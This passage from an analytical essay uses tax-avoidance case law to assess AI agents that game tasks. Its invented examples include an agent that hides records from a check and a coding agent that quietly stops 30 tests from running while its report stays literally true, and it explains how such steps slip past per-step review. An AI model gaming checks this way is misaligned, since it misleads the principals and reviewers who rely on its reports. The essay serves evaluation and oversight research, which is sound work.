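| Both | passes | complete set of records | 100 |

The measure is 100 − 60 − 40 + 40 = 40. Archiving alone adds 20 points and restoring alone adds nothing, but the two together add 60, so 40 of those points come from combining them.

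An honest agent might archive the records, repair them in the archive, restore them and then run the check. If it skips the archiving, its repair script finds nothing to repair and the check fails. If it skips the restoring, the check passes but 4,000 records are missing. The four scores are the same as before, and I is again 40.

A high value therefore proves only that two steps depended on each other. Good solutions to hard problems contain many steps that are useless alone, and an agent that could not combine such steps would be of little help with long tasks. The two runs differ in what they produced for the company. If the reviewer counts repaired records in the live database instead of points, the honest run produces 4,000 with both steps and none otherwise, while the gamed run produces none, whichever steps it includes. The reviewer has to know what the task was for before choosing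 to count repaired records.

The value of I also depends on how the run is scored. Suppose an agent honestly repairs the records in two batches of 2,000. If the score is 1 for a passed check and 0 for a failed one, neither batch is enough to pass alone, so I is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1. If the score is the number of repaired records, I is 4,000 − 2,000 − 2,000 + 0 = 0. The batches are the same in both cases, but pass-or-fail scoring makes any two pieces of work look dependent when both are needed to pass.

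A low value does not show that a run is acceptable either. An agent might archive the incomplete records and also change the check's settings so that it skips them. Either trick alone is enough to pass the check, so on the same pass-or-fail score I is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1. Both tricks defeat the purpose of the task, but a reviewer who removed one at a time would see no change in the score.

### Replaying a run with a step removed

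A reviewer who can restart an agent from a saved copy can also replay the run with one step left out, but it is hard to decide how to treat everything that came after that step.

One option is to leave out a step and repeat the agent's later commands exactly. This shows whether the score depended on the missing step, but some of the commands may no longer make sense. For example, a command to restore records from an archive that does not exist may stop with an error, and the score then also measures the effect of that error.

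The other option is to let the agent choose its own next steps. It may then find another way to do the same thing, such as exporting the 4,000 records to a file and deleting them from the database. The score would stay high, and the reviewer might wrongly conclude that removing the records from the database had never mattered. The reviewer also has to decide what the agent sees in place of the missing step. If the agent receives a message refusing access to the archive, it learns something the original agent did not know and may behave more carefully as a result.

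For the measure I, repeating the commands, with harmless replacements for those that fail, is usually better than letting the agent continue. Letting it continue instead measures how determined the agent was to reach the result.

Agents do not behave the same way every time, so a reviewer who lets them continue has to average over several replays. Suppose the scores in each version have a standard deviation of 30 points, and the reviewer replays each of the four versions 25 times, for a total of 100 replays for one pair of steps. The standard error of I is then 2 × 30 ÷ √25 = 12 points. The reviewer could clearly distinguish a value of 40 from zero, but not a value of 10.

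A run of 200 steps contains 19,900 pairs of steps. Replaying the run once without each step and once without each pair would take 20,100 replays, not counting repeats. In practice the reviewer has to choose a few suspicious pairs first. Pairs that the agent listed together in its plan are good candidates, as are pairs in which one step undoes the effect of the other.

It may be easier to leave the steps alone and change the check. This test also comes closer to the question the Seventh Circuit asked about the Garb-Stern group. The reviewer goes back to just before the archiving, changes the check so that it counts archived records, makes sure the agent can see the change, and watches whether it still moves the records. An agent that meant to repair the records in the archive still has as much reason to move them, but one that moved them only to pass the check no longer has a reason to.

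## Setting aside inserted steps and rebuilding the transaction

A judge who has treated a series of steps as one transaction still has to say what that transaction was. In *Ramsay* this was easy, because the money had gone round in a circle and left neither a gain nor a loss. In *Furniss v Dawson* the House of Lords had to describe a direct sale that the family had never signed. Similarly, a reviewer who has decided that an agent's archiving, checking and restoring belong together has to say what the agent did, if it did not repair the database.

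In *Commissioners of Inland Revenue v McGuckian* (1997), the House of Lords explained that a judge who has disregarded the inserted steps applies the words of the tax Act to what is left. The judge therefore needs a way to tell that a step had no purpose other than avoiding tax, and a way to describe what is left without inventing anything.

### Finding that a step had no purpose of its own

The US Tax Court's *Esmark, Inc., et al. v. Comm* (1988) compares two older cases with nearly the same steps but opposite results. In each, a buyer wanted some of a company's assets, bought shares in the company, and then exchanged the shares for the assets.

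In *Idol* (1962), the seller was the company's only shareholder and needed cash to pay personal debts. He did not want to part with any shares, the buyer did not want to keep any, and the company had no reason to reduce its capital. He still owned the whole company after the exchange. The court disregarded the share sale and taxed the steps as if the company had sold the assets and paid him a dividend.

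In *Standard Linen* (1959), several shareholders of the Model Laundry Company wanted to sell their shares. The exchange removed 45,476 of the company's 61,795 shares from outside ownership, and the company gave up its linen-supply business. The court upheld the share sale, even though the sellers had acted partly to save tax.

In both cases, the judges asked whether anyone wanted the step for its own effect and compared the position before it with the position after, so they could decide without guessing at private thoughts. The same tests work for the database run. Nobody at the company had any use for keeping 4,000 records in the archive for a few seconds, and the records came back unchanged. In the honest version, the agent used the archive as a place to work, and the records came back with addresses added.

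### Steps with a small real purpose

Many steps have one large purpose connected with the rule and a small one of their own. Esmark's deal with Mobil is an example. In 1980 Esmark, a holding company, wanted to dispose of its energy business and buy back about half of its shares. Mobil wanted the oil company inside that business. A cash sale would have exposed Esmark to tax on a gain of about $453 million. Instead, Mobil bought 11.9 million Esmark shares, about 54 per cent of the total, from the public at $60 each. Later on the day it completed the purchase, it exchanged them for nearly all of Vickers, the Esmark subsidiary that owned the oil company. Under the law at the time, a parent company could exchange shares in certain subsidiaries for its own shares without paying tax on the subsidiary shares' rise in value.

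Tax was the most important reason for this arrangement, but the US Tax Court found two others. Esmark would never hold a large amount of cash that might attract a cheap takeover bid. And because Mobil made the offer, Esmark's shareholders would have less reason to sue Esmark over the price, which mattered to Esmark because long litigation over an offer it made in 1974 had only recently ended.

Should reasons of that size be enough to protect a step from being set aside? If any genuine purpose were enough, planners would always find one, but a test that looked only at the main purpose would condemn a good deal of ordinary business, in which tax often decides between two sensible ways of doing the same thing. The court did not have to choose between these tests, because Esmark needed somebody to buy those shares and Mobil's purchase was therefore an essential part of how the company shrank.

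For an agent, a reviewer can ask whether a competent person would have taken that step for the small purpose, in that way and at that moment, if there had been no check to pass. Suppose archiving the 4,000 records makes the check run three seconds faster. That is a real benefit, but nobody would move customer records out of a live database to get it. If the agent had to move them to rebuild an index that the staff had asked for, rebuilding the index explains the step, and the reviewer should leave it in the account of the run.

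Leaving the step in does not make the task complete, because the records still have no addresses. A reviewer who can't decide about a small purpose can therefore give the agent the benefit of the doubt on that step without having to accept the result.

### The direct route

American courts often describe what remains by comparing the route taken with a simpler one. The Tax Adviser quotes a 1982 Tax Court case, *Smith*, in which the court imagined a taxpayer who wants to get from A to D and stops at B and C only because stopping there changes the tax. The court may ignore the stops and tax the trip from A to D. To do this, it has to establish each party's position at the start and at the end, find the simplest route from one to the other, and apply the rule to that route.

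This works only if one route really is simpler. In *Esmark*, the court found three:

| Route | First step | Second step |
|---|---|---|
| Distribute, then sell | Esmark gives its shareholders Vickers shares in exchange for Esmark shares | The shareholders sell the Vickers shares for cash |
| Sell, then buy back | Esmark sells Vickers for cash | Esmark uses the cash to buy back its own shares |
| Route taken | Mobil buys Esmark shares from the public | Esmark exchanges Vickers for those shares |

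Each route took two steps and left Esmark, its shareholders and the buyer in the same relative positions. Neither route had an unnecessary step to set aside, so Esmark could pick the one with the least tax.

The IRS wanted to tax Esmark as if it had sold Vickers for cash and then bought back its own shares. Judge Cohen objected that this "does not simply combine steps; it invents new ones", since Esmark never received Mobil's money or made its shareholders an offer. She relied on *Grove* (1973), in which a man gave a company's shares to an institution and the company then bought them from the institution. The IRS had tried to tax him as if he had sold the shares to the company and given away the cash. The Tax Adviser reports that later case law also requires the IRS's alternative account to explain all the results of the transaction, not just the taxable ones.

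The line between removing a step and inventing one is not perfectly sharp. Taking the extra company out of *Furniss v Dawson* produces a direct sale that the two parties never made, although the shares did pass from the family to the buyer, and the buyer paid for them. By contrast, the IRS's version of *Esmark* included a receipt of cash and a share offer, neither of which appeared in the records.

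A fair objection to the decision is that Mobil owned the Esmark shares for only part of one day and, like the buyer in *Idol*, did not want them. Judge Cohen accepted that the two versions were economically the same. Esmark won because the tax rule depended on form, and Congress had abolished that rule by the time she wrote. The case is good authority against inventing steps but weaker authority for respecting a very brief holding.

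### What the principal would have accepted

For an agent, we can also ask whether the principal (the person or organisation the agent works for) would have accepted the direct route if the agent had proposed it openly. This question has no counterpart in the tax cases.

The database run began with 4,000 incomplete records and ended with the same records still incomplete and a passed check. The simplest way to get that result is to leave the database alone and record a pass, which no company would agree to. The honest run ended with 4,000 complete records, and the simplest way to get that result is to repair the records where they are. The company would gladly agree to that, so moving the records through the archive in that run was only a choice of method.

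The reviewer should ask about the direct route rather than the one taken, because a busy manager might approve "Archive the incomplete records, verify the database and restore the archive" as careful maintenance. If the principal is available, the reviewer should describe the direct route neutrally before revealing how the run ended, because people who have just learned of a trick tend to say they would have refused everything.

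*Esmark* suggests that an evaluator should not condemn a run by comparing it with a solution nobody asked for. If the agent fills in the missing addresses from customers' past orders, the evaluator may think it should have written to all 4,000 customers, or redesigned the sign-up form to prevent the problem from recurring. Either might have been better, but the company asked for neither. When several honest routes are equally direct, the agent may also choose the one most likely to pass. If the check is for postcodes, and the billing records include them more reliably than the delivery records, the agent does nothing wrong by using the billing records.

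Evaluators should also be careful about changing the order of steps. The judge in *Smith* said that a court could reorder them, but other courts have been reluctant to. Imagining a different order is a good way to expose a trick, as Lord Russell showed with Rawling's trust, but it is a poor basis for a verdict because the agent may have had a reason for the order it chose.

### Keeping the parts that stand on their own

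In 1980 the advisers to Earl Fitzwilliam's estate used a scheme to avoid capital transfer tax, a tax on gifts and inheritances. The scheme gave Lady Fitzwilliam short-lived interests, The Independent reported in July 1993. The House of Lords held that the scheme was not a single composite transaction, so those interests kept their own effect and the scheme worked. According to a case summary of *Fitzwilliam (Countess) and Others v Inland Revenue Commissioners*, planning the steps in advance was not enough, and the Revenue could not choose which steps to count, because leaving some out at its own option made the exercise artificial.

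A reviewer of an agent can easily make the Revenue's mistake. Suppose the agent messaged the company before running the check to explain that the archived records would not be counted. If the reviewer's account includes the archiving, the pass and the restoration but omits the message, the run looks like a deception rather than a workaround that the company knew about and could have stopped.

A gamed run can also include useful work. If the agent had repaired 1,000 records and hidden the other 3,000 from the check, setting aside the archiving and restoring would leave 1,000 repaired records and a check that should have failed. The reviewer should still credit the agent for the 1,000 repairs.

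### Routes that the instructions offer

In the Sixth Circuit's *Summa Holdings Inc. v. Comm* (2017), the taxpayers used two devices that Congress had created to reduce tax. One was a DISC, a shell company to which an exporter can pay commissions that escape corporate income tax. The other was the Roth IRA, a retirement account that pays out tax-free. In 2008, savers could contribute at most $5,000 to a Roth IRA, and the Benenson family's two sons earned too much to contribute at all.

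In 2001 each son's account paid $1,500 for shares in a new DISC. The family's manufacturing group, Summa Holdings, then paid commissions to the DISC, which distributed them as dividends to a holding company. The holding company paid tax at 33 per cent and passed the rest to the sons' accounts as dividends. Between 2002 and 2008 the family moved $5,182,314 from Summa to the accounts in this way. The IRS recast the 2008 payments as dividends to Summa's main shareholders, followed by excessive contributions to the sons' accounts.

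The Sixth Circuit refused. Judge Sutton accepted that courts can look past a false label, for example when a company pays fees for services that nobody performed. But Congress had designed the DISC as a shell and had allowed retirement accounts to own DISC shares. The IRS's version also took two steps, just like the family's, so it was no more direct. He borrowed a comparison from the law professor Joseph Isenbergh: someone who calls a dog a cow does not qualify for a subsidy for cows, but someone who buys a cow to get the subsidy does.

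The IRS's best argument was that nobody in Congress had meant the two devices to work together. Judge Sutton thought this might well be true and left it for Congress to fix. The IRS might have done better to challenge the valuation of the shares, which it never did. The two accounts paid $3,000 in total for a company that would soon bring them millions.

Suppose the company's instructions had said that the agent may archive any record whose address it cannot trace, and that such records do not count in the check. If the agent searches properly, traces none of the 4,000 and archives them all, it has not gamed the task, even if the company expected only a handful. If it marks them untraceable without searching, it has mislabeled them.

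In the original example, the company let the agent archive records for maintenance but never offered archiving as a way to satisfy the check. *Summa* makes this distinction less clear, because Congress had allowed each piece and the court protected the combination. Judge Sutton's justification was that Congress drafts the tax code precisely. A two-sentence task is not drafted that precisely, so a reviewer should ask whether the instructions offer the whole sequence of steps, not only whether they permit each one.

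### A rule that taxes the direct route

Parliament has sometimes written the comparison into statute. Section 75A of the Finance Act 2003 applies to stamp duty land tax, which buyers pay on land. If an interest in land passes from one person to another through several transactions, and the tax on them is less than the tax on a direct transfer, the court ignores the land transactions in the series and taxes an imaginary direct transfer, without requiring proof of a motive.

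*The Tower One St George Wharf Limited v The Commissioners for HMRC* (Court of Appeal, 2025) concerned a 50-storey building in London that had cost the Berkeley group about £30 million and was worth about £200 million. The group wanted to put the tower in a separate company to contain the risks of the development and make borrowing easier. Its advisers suggested an indirect route intended to save corporation tax. On 5 July 2011 one group company leased the tower to a new company, B64, for £30.2 million. Tower One, the company meant to end up with the building, bought B64 for £170 million, and B64 transferred the lease to Tower One for another £30.2 million. The group had commercial reasons for moving the tower, but those reasons did not explain the use of B64, and the plan to save corporation tax failed.

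Section 75A applied by a margin of £1, which at 4 per cent was worth 4p in tax. On the court's analysis, the actual transactions should have been taxed on £230,447,628, while the payments it counted towards the imaginary transfer came to £230,447,629.

The group argued that a direct transfer would have had no tax-avoidance purpose and would have qualified for the exemption for transfers within a group. Lady Justice Falk held that section 75A replaces the land transactions but not people's actual reasons at the time. She added that in many cases nobody could say clearly what the parties' purposes would have been in a transaction they never carried out. The ruling may be overturned, because the UK Supreme Court agreed in April to hear the group's appeal (*Permission to Appeal*, 2026). According to RegFollower, the appeal covers both of the group's arguments on section 75A. The section also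 has other limits. In *HC-One No 1 Limited v The Commissioners for HMRC*, a judge held that it did not recharacterise a set of acquisitions within a group.

A developer could write a similar rule for agents, for example that the check counts every record the database held at the start, wherever it is now. The reviewer would no longer have to prove why the agent moved anything. But the rule has to count repairs the agent made in the archive, or it will fail the honest run. It can also count the same thing twice. In *Tower One*, the £30 million cost of the building was included twice in the total, and Simmons & Simmons' *Complex statutory construction* (2026) warns that tax may now be due on more than the property is worth in such schemes. Similarly, a scoring rule that takes off points for the archiving, the restoring and the false pass penalizes one failure three times.

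### When the whole-series view helps the person judged

Judge Sutton complained in *Summa* that, as far as he knew, the IRS had never recast a transaction to lower someone's tax. The British approach can also help taxpayers. In *The Vaccine Research Limited Partnership & Anor v The Commissioners for HMRC* (First-tier Tribunal, 2025), the taxpayers asked the tribunal to consider the series of transactions as a whole, and they won.

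The partners had contributed £114 million to a vaccine research partnership, £86 million of it borrowed. Only £14 million reached the company hired to do the research. The borrowed £86 million went into a deposit that guaranteed licence fees of about £124 million over 15 years, and the fees repaid the partners' loans with interest. The partnership claimed to have spent £193 million on research, but in earlier proceedings the tribunals allowed about £14 million of that. The Revenue then tried to tax the licence fees as income.

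The partners first argued that, under the contracts, the money had gone back to the bank and there were no licence fees. The First-tier Tribunal rejected this because the contracts were genuine and the money had passed through the accounts as they required. It accepted their second argument, that money moving in a planned circle was not "income" under the statute. The result seems fair, because the Revenue had benefited from having the circular payments disregarded when the partners claimed a loss, and it would have been odd to count the same payments as income when taxing them.

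Slaughter and May's *Tax and the City* (2025) calls such a win unusual. RPC's *Tribunal accepts taxpayers' Ramsay argument and allows their appeals* (2025) contrasts it with *Lynch v HMRC*, decided shortly before, in which the tribunal taxed one part of a composite transaction even though the scheme as a whole had failed.

An agent's step can likewise look bad on its own but harmless as part of the whole run. For example, a log entry might show that the agent switched off a validation rule on the live database. A monitor that sees only this entry should raise an alarm. The rest of the log shows that the rule was rejecting every edit to a record without a postcode. The agent loaded 4,000 repaired addresses, switched the rule back on and ran it over the entire database, so every record was still validated. A reviewer who is willing to read a run as a whole to condemn it must also be willing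 to clear a run on that basis.

*Lynch* suggests a limit on setting aside inserted steps. If the developer had forbidden the agent to switch the rule off, or if staff entered faulty records while it was off, switching it off had consequences that the rest of the run did not cancel.

### Correcting a result and penalising conduct

Recharacterising a transaction corrects the tax, as in *Ramsay*, but a penalty needs a separate ground. In *Summa*, the Tax Court accepted the IRS's recharacterisation but refused to uphold a $56,182 accuracy-related penalty. The Sixth Circuit later reversed the ruling on recharacterisation.

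In *Tower One*, the Berkeley group could probably have moved the tower directly, for its commercial reasons alone, and paid nothing. Instead it owed £8 million because of a scheme that saved no corporation tax, a result its lawyer called punitive. Lady Justice Falk answered that Parliament had chosen to deny the exemption to anyone with an avoidance purpose, whether or not the avoidance worked. The extra cost came from that choice, not from rebuilding the transaction.

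Reviewers of agent runs also make separate decisions that require different findings. A reviewer can mark a task as not done without finding the agent at fault, but needs to know what the task was for and what remains of the run once the empty steps are removed.

To correct the damage, the reviewer has to find out what changed and who relied on it. For example, three orders may have failed while the records were in the archive, or a manager may have told a client that the database was clean. Someone then has to repeat the orders, withdraw the passed check and tell the client. The reviewer does not have to show that the agent gamed anything, because an honest agent can cause the same damage.

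Penalising the behaviour in training requires the most evidence. The reviewer should be satisfied that the inserted step had no adequate purpose of its own, that the instructions did not offer the route the agent took, and that the agent had enough information to tell what the task was for. Reruns should also show that the model tends to behave this way, since training against a one-off accident would achieve little.

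Why penalise at all, if the run already scores zero? A zero treats gaming like an honest failure. Suppose a successful run scores 1, an honest failure scores 0, and a reviewer catches gaming with probability d and gives it a score of −p. A gamed run that escapes notice scores 1, so gaming earns on average

(1 − d) − dp.

If the reviewer catches a share d of cases and there is no penalty, gaming earns 1 − d, which is more than an honest failure earns unless the reviewer catches every case. Gaming becomes the worse choice only when the penalty p is greater than (1 − d)/d, which is 0.25 if the reviewer catches 80 per cent of cases and 1 if the reviewer catches half.

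The penalty also applies to honest runs that the reviewer misjudges. If the reviewer wrongly condemns an honest success, the run loses 1 + p instead of 1. An unreliable reviewer therefore makes a large penalty both more necessary and more harmful. The solution is better detection, which depends partly on agents reporting what they did. An agent that games the check and reports it should therefore never score lower than one that games the check and doesn't report it.

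## A worked example: a coding agent and a slow test suite

The database run has only one sensible explanation once a reviewer has seen all of it. Real runs are often less clear, so this section uses another invented case, which ends with a step that might be innocent.

A software company has 400 automatic tests, small programs that try out parts of its product and report errors. All of them run every night. A nightly run takes 40 minutes, or 280 minutes a week, and 30 slow tests account for 32 of the 40 minutes. The company asks a coding agent to get the nightly run under 10 minutes and total test time under 60 minutes a week, without deleting or disabling any test. The agent makes four changes:

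1. It labels the 30 tests "slow".
2. It excludes tests with that label from the nightly run.
3. It creates a weekly job that runs them.
4. Later, before the job has run for the first time, it removes the job's schedule "to save cost".

The agent reports that the nightly run takes 8 minutes, that weekly test time is 56 minutes and that all 400 tests are still in place. This is accurate, but the 30 slow tests never run again.

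| Stage | Nightly run | Test time per week | Weekly runs of each slow test |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 40 minutes | 280 minutes | 7 |
| After steps 1 and 2 | 8 minutes | 56 minutes | 0 |
| After step 3 | 8 minutes | 88 minutes | 1 |
| After step 4 | 8 minutes | 56 minutes | 0 |

### Why each change would pass review

A label does not affect which tests run. Moving slow tests out of a nightly run is sensible if something else runs them, and the agent can say in its description of step 2 that a weekly job will follow. Step 3 adds testing. Step 4 is a one-line edit that saves 32 minutes a week and leaves the job available for anyone to start by hand. To object to it, a reviewer would have to remember that the nightly run no longer includes those tests.

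Agents do not often make changes like steps 2 to 4, but reviewers accept most of them. Ghaleb (2026), in *When AI Agents Touch CI/CD Configurations*, studied 33,580 pull requests (proposed changes to a software project) from five coding agents. About 7 per cent changed the settings for automatic building and testing. Projects accepted 67.77 per cent of these, compared with 71.80 per cent of the others. Automatic builds succeeded about equally often for pull requests with and without such changes, which Ghaleb took as a sign that agents handle the settings reliably. But a build can also succeed because it no longer runs the tests that would have failed.

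An audit that looks for particular forbidden acts could miss this run too. *FrogNano* (2026), which describes training a small coding agent, has an audit code for adding a skip mark to an existing test. The label "slow" is not a skip mark, and the agent changed the schedule without touching the tests again. *Fixed or Deleted?* (2026) reports a similar problem in an experiment where agents told to fix any problems that a pull request introduced often removed the new feature instead. One model, Fable, did so in 44 of 125 runs when it worked alone, and in none when a review tool reported removed features. But in one case an agent emptied a file instead of deleting it, which the tool's deletion check did not cover. Similarly, the weekly job in this run still exists but has no schedule to start it.

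### How steps 3 and 4 cancel out

If the agent had stopped at step 2, the suite would run the same 370 tests in the same number of minutes as it does after step 4.

Judges have often dealt with steps like these. In the House of Lords, Lord Wilberforce compared the two assets in *Ramsay* to particles with opposite charges that live very briefly, then "cancel each other out and disappear". The trust's option in *Watts* lasted about six days. In Schofield's case, Lady Justice Hallett described the options as "created merely to be destroyed", as quoted in Accountancy Age's *Court blows PwC-marketed tax scheme out of the water*.

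The dependence measure leads to the same conclusion. Let the score be the number of limits the run meets, with steps 1 and 2 fixed. The score is 2 with steps 3 and 4, 1 with step 3 alone, 2 with step 4 alone and 2 with neither, so the measure is 2 − 1 − 2 + 2 = 1. The two steps interact because step 4 repairs the damage step 3 did to the weekly total. But together they don't raise the score, which is 2 with both or neither.

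If the agent was gaming the task, it probably created the job in step 3 to make step 2 acceptable. A reviewer who saw 30 tests removed from the nightly run without being moved elsewhere would probably have called them disabled. This explanation works only if someone was approving the changes as they arrived. If nobody was going to look before the end, an agent that cared only about the two limits had little reason to create a job that broke one of them, so the job is some evidence that the agent first meant to keep the job. An evaluator should therefore find out who reviewed the changes, and when, before drawing conclusions from the pattern.

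### The run under each test

Suppose a reviewer did approve the changes one at a time, and the agent's task list, written before step 2, already included removing the schedule.

| Test | Verdict | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The run defeats it, because tests that never run cannot find errors | The instruction, and every test schedule after step 4 |
| Plan | The series was pre-ordained | A task list from before step 2 that includes step 4 |
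| Binding commitment | Keeps the steps apart, because the agent could have kept the schedule | A script or timer that would have removed it automatically |
| Mutual interdependence | Uncertain | Whether the agent would have created the job if it could not remove the schedule |
| End result | Joins the steps | The task list, or reruns that nearly always end the same way |
| Direct route | Stop running the 30 tests, which the company would refuse | The schedules at the start and end, and the company's answer to a neutral description |

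The agent's best argument about the instruction's purpose is that programmers often use "disable" to mean marking a test so that the test software skips it. On that reading, the company ruled out two ways of losing a test and did not mention scheduling. Watts made a similar argument about his bond, because Parliament had put anti-avoidance rules in other parts of the same schedule to the Act but not in his part. The Court of Appeal still counted both payments. The company's purpose is at least as easy to identify as Parliament's. The company wanted the tests to keep finding errors, not just to keep the files, and the agent could have worked that out from the instruction. In other coding tasks too, a deliverable can exist without doing its job. In *Building to the Test* (2026), an agent with access to the tests satisfied them with a throwaway demonstration and left the library that the user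 had requested unused or missing.

Whether the steps were mutually interdependent is uncertain because it depends on whose aims the evaluator considers. For the company, a weekly run of the slow tests would be useful whether or not anything followed it, so step 3 was not fruitless alone. For an agent trying to meet both limits, the job was counterproductive because it raised the weekly total from 56 to 88 minutes. The tax cases concern what the participants wanted, so the agent's aims seem the right ones to use. An evaluator could rerun the task with an agent that has permission to create schedules but not to remove them. Step 3 had some purpose of its own if the agent still creates the weekly job, and probably depended on step 4 if it doesn't.

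The binding commitment test is of little use here, as with most agent runs. Lord Keith's version of the British standard fits better. In the extracts from *Craven v White* that Tax Management India publishes, he said that two transactions are pre-ordained only if, at the time of the first, the taxpayer can "for all practical purposes" secure the second. The agent had that control because it could remove the schedule at any time. But it could equally have left the schedule alone, so the task list is still needed to show that it planned the removal.

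The evaluator doesn't have to invent any part of the direct route, because removing steps 3 and 4 leaves steps 1 and 2, which the agent took. The company's likely refusal is also easy to predict, because its original request ruled out disabling tests.

An evaluator who has the task list should conclude that the agent gamed the task. Without the list, the same four actions could also mean that the agent created the job in good faith, added 32 minutes to 56, saw that the total was too high and removed the schedule. In that case, step 4 was a change of mind, and a judge following *Craven v White* would keep it separate from the earlier steps.

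The run fails even then. The agent had itself removed the 30 tests from the nightly run before step 4, so it had every reason to know that nothing else would run them. Removing their only schedule disabled them, whatever the agent had intended earlier. The evaluator can conclude this without proof of a plan by comparing the project just before and just after step 4.

### An honest run that misses the weekly limit

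Now suppose the agent takes steps 1 to 3 and stops. It reports that the nightly run takes 8 minutes but weekly test time is 88 minutes, and asks the company to raise the weekly limit to 90. It also explains that an error that only a slow test can find may go unnoticed for up to a week instead of a day.

Most of the legal tests that join the steps of the gamed run also join the steps of this one. The agent planned the labels, the exclusion and the weekly job together. The labels would be pointless if nothing used them, and the exclusion would break the company's instruction if no other job ran the excluded tests. So the evaluator should treat the three steps as a single change that moves 30 tests from a nightly run to a weekly one. The company might prefer something else, but it can see what this change does.

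A score that counted only how many limits each run appeared to meet would give this honest run one point and the gamed run two. The evaluator should mark the honest run as partly complete, because it misses the weekly limit by more than 28 minutes, but still rank it above a run that only appears to meet both limits.

The agent could have met both limits honestly by speeding up the slow tests, if it could cut their combined time from 32 minutes to less than 4. The other 370 tests already take 56 minutes a week. It could also have run the slow tests in rotation. If each takes the average time, about 64 seconds, running three a week would bring the weekly total to 59.2 minutes, and a night that included one would take just over 9 minutes. Both figures are within the limits. Every test would still run, but each slow one would run only once every ten weeks.

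The rotation is hard to classify. It defeats the company's purpose less than stopping the tests does, but a slow test that runs five times a year gives little protection against errors. The company did not specify how often a test has to run, and its purpose does not imply a number. The agent should describe the rotation as an option and let the company choose. If the agent adopted it without asking but clearly reported the ten-week gap, the evaluator could call the solution weak but should not call it specification gaming.

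The verdict on the honest run could change depending on what happened after the agent asked for a higher limit. If the agent received no answer and then removed the schedule without saying so, the honest run became the gamed one. If the company replied that the 60-minute limit mattered more and that it could do without the slow tests, it changed its instruction, and the agent would be following the new instruction by removing the schedule.

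### Another agent removes the schedule three weeks later

Suppose the company agrees to the 90-minute limit and the weekly job runs three times. Then someone asks a maintenance agent to tidy up the project's scheduled jobs. The agent finds that nobody has opened the weekly job's results and removes the schedule. The project ends up as it did in the gamed run, with 370 tests running every night and 30 not running at all.

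The coding agent's work and the removal do not count as one transaction under any of the tests. The coding agent had no plan to remove the schedule, and it could not make the maintenance agent do so. The weekly job was useful on its own because it could have found an error on any of its three runs. As in *Linton*, what could happen during the gap matters more than its length.

The steps in the Bowater land sale, one of the appeals decided with *Craven v White*, were more closely linked than those in the coding agent's run, and the Revenue still lost. According to the extracts from Tax Management India, the Bowater group was negotiating to sell land to a company called Milton Pipes. In March 1980 it first sold the land to five of its own companies, each of which could claim a £50,000 exemption. Milton Pipes broke off the talks in July, came back the following February and bought the land in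 October 1981. Bowater hoped for a sale to Milton Pipes when it divided the land, whereas the coding agent had no reason to expect that someone would remove its schedule.

An evaluator who sees only the project's final state could easily treat the removal as the last step of a scheme. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected this reasoning in *Gordon*, calling it "little more than a fortuity" that Pacific had distributed the rest of its Northwest shares by the time of the lawsuit.

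The coding agent should therefore keep the credit for its work. The maintenance agent's run needs its own review, based on the request it received and what it could see. It should have checked whether any other job ran the slow tests, and an evaluator can fault it for not checking without accusing it of gaming anything. Current models are inconsistent at this kind of care. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (Wu, Pappu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models act unprompted on a need that is nobody's job. The flagship models of Google, OpenAI and Anthropic passed between 54 and 87 per cent of these tests, even though the researchers counted only tasks that each model could solve alone. The company needs to restore its test schedule regardless of who is at fault.

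A comment in the weekly job's settings could change this verdict. Suppose the coding agent had written "temporary, safe to remove" there, even though the company had agreed to keep the job. If the coding agent also knew that the maintenance agent removes every job with such a comment, it could effectively ensure the job's removal. The "unrelated" request would then be the means of carrying out the coding agent's plan. If it didn't know about the maintenance agent, the comment would be misleading but would not prove a plan.

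### A plausible reason in the agent's notes

In the last variation, the agent takes all four steps itself, but no task list mentions step 4 in advance. The agent writes in its notes that the schedule can be removed because the company's release process already runs all 400 tests before each new version, and the weekly job only repeats them.

If this were true, the slow tests would still find errors, and the evaluator would only have to ask whether the company meant the 60 minutes to include test time in the release process. But suppose the release process copies its settings from the nightly run. Then the note was accurate when the agent began, and step 2 made it false.

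The legal tests give the most conflicting results for this run. It still defeats the company's purpose, because the slow tests do not run, and the company would still refuse a direct request to stop running them. But if the agent believed its note, it had no plan to disable anything, and removing an apparently redundant job is an ordinary way to save time. Under the end-result test, the steps would then be treated separately, because the agent never intended the result it produced. If the agent wrote the note to justify a decision it had already made, the same test would probably treat the steps as one transaction.

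In *Penrod*, the judge accepted the family's testimony on one matter and rejected it on another. According to the judgment, reproduced by Tax Notes, Jack Penrod's relatives testified that they had meant to keep their McDonald's shares. The judge believed them, partly because they had gone on working for McDonald's and hoped to run restaurants of their own. They also claimed losses from a partnership they said they had invested in. One of them could not remember the partnership's name and had refused to pay the bank's fee for copies of his cheques. Another produced a cheque with only "Apts" written in the corner. The partnership's organiser had never heard of any of them, and the judge disallowed the losses.

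The evaluator can check the agent's note against its actions in the same way, using the log to see whether and when the agent opened the release settings. If the agent read them before step 2 and did not notice that they copied the nightly run, the note looks like an honest mistake. If it never opened them, the claim is a guess at best. If it read them after step 2, when they plainly left out the slow tests, the note is very hard to believe. Until the evaluator has checked, it can fairly conclude only that the task is incomplete and the company should restore the schedule, not that the agent gamed anything.

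The log may not settle the matter, because an agent can read a file and misunderstand it. The evaluator could then change what the agent believes and see whether its behaviour changes, which is the method used in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026). The evaluator restarts the agent just before step 4 with release settings that clearly exclude slow tests, and makes sure the agent reads them. If the agent now keeps the schedule in 18 of 20 reruns, the reason in its notes was probably real. If it still removes the schedule in 17 of 20 and gives a different reason each time, the release process probably had little to do with the decision.

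The weekly limit would then be the most likely explanation. Raising it to 100 minutes would be an ambiguous test, because an agent trying to please the company and an agent trying to pass its check would both have less reason to remove the schedule. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* gives a similar example, in which a model that learns that its grader prefers a certain style of code may adopt it for the grader's sake, or because it infers that the user wants it too. It would be better to leave the limit at 60 minutes and tell the agent, truthfully, that the automatic check does not count weekly jobs. An agent that removed the schedule because the company wanted less test time would still have that reason, but an agent that removed it to pass the check would no longer need to.

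## Judging each step or the whole run: what experiments on agents show

The evaluator of the coding agent had the complete log, every test schedule and enough time to rerun the agent. Few runs get that much attention, so anyone who trains or supervises agents has to decide what to look at. They have three main options:

1. They can score only the outcome. This is cheap, and it leaves the agent free to find methods that nobody has thought of. It works best when the test captures everything that matters, as the rules of Go do.
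2. They can approve each step before anyone knows how the run will turn out, judging it by what it seems likely to contribute. This can stop a harmful step before the agent takes it.
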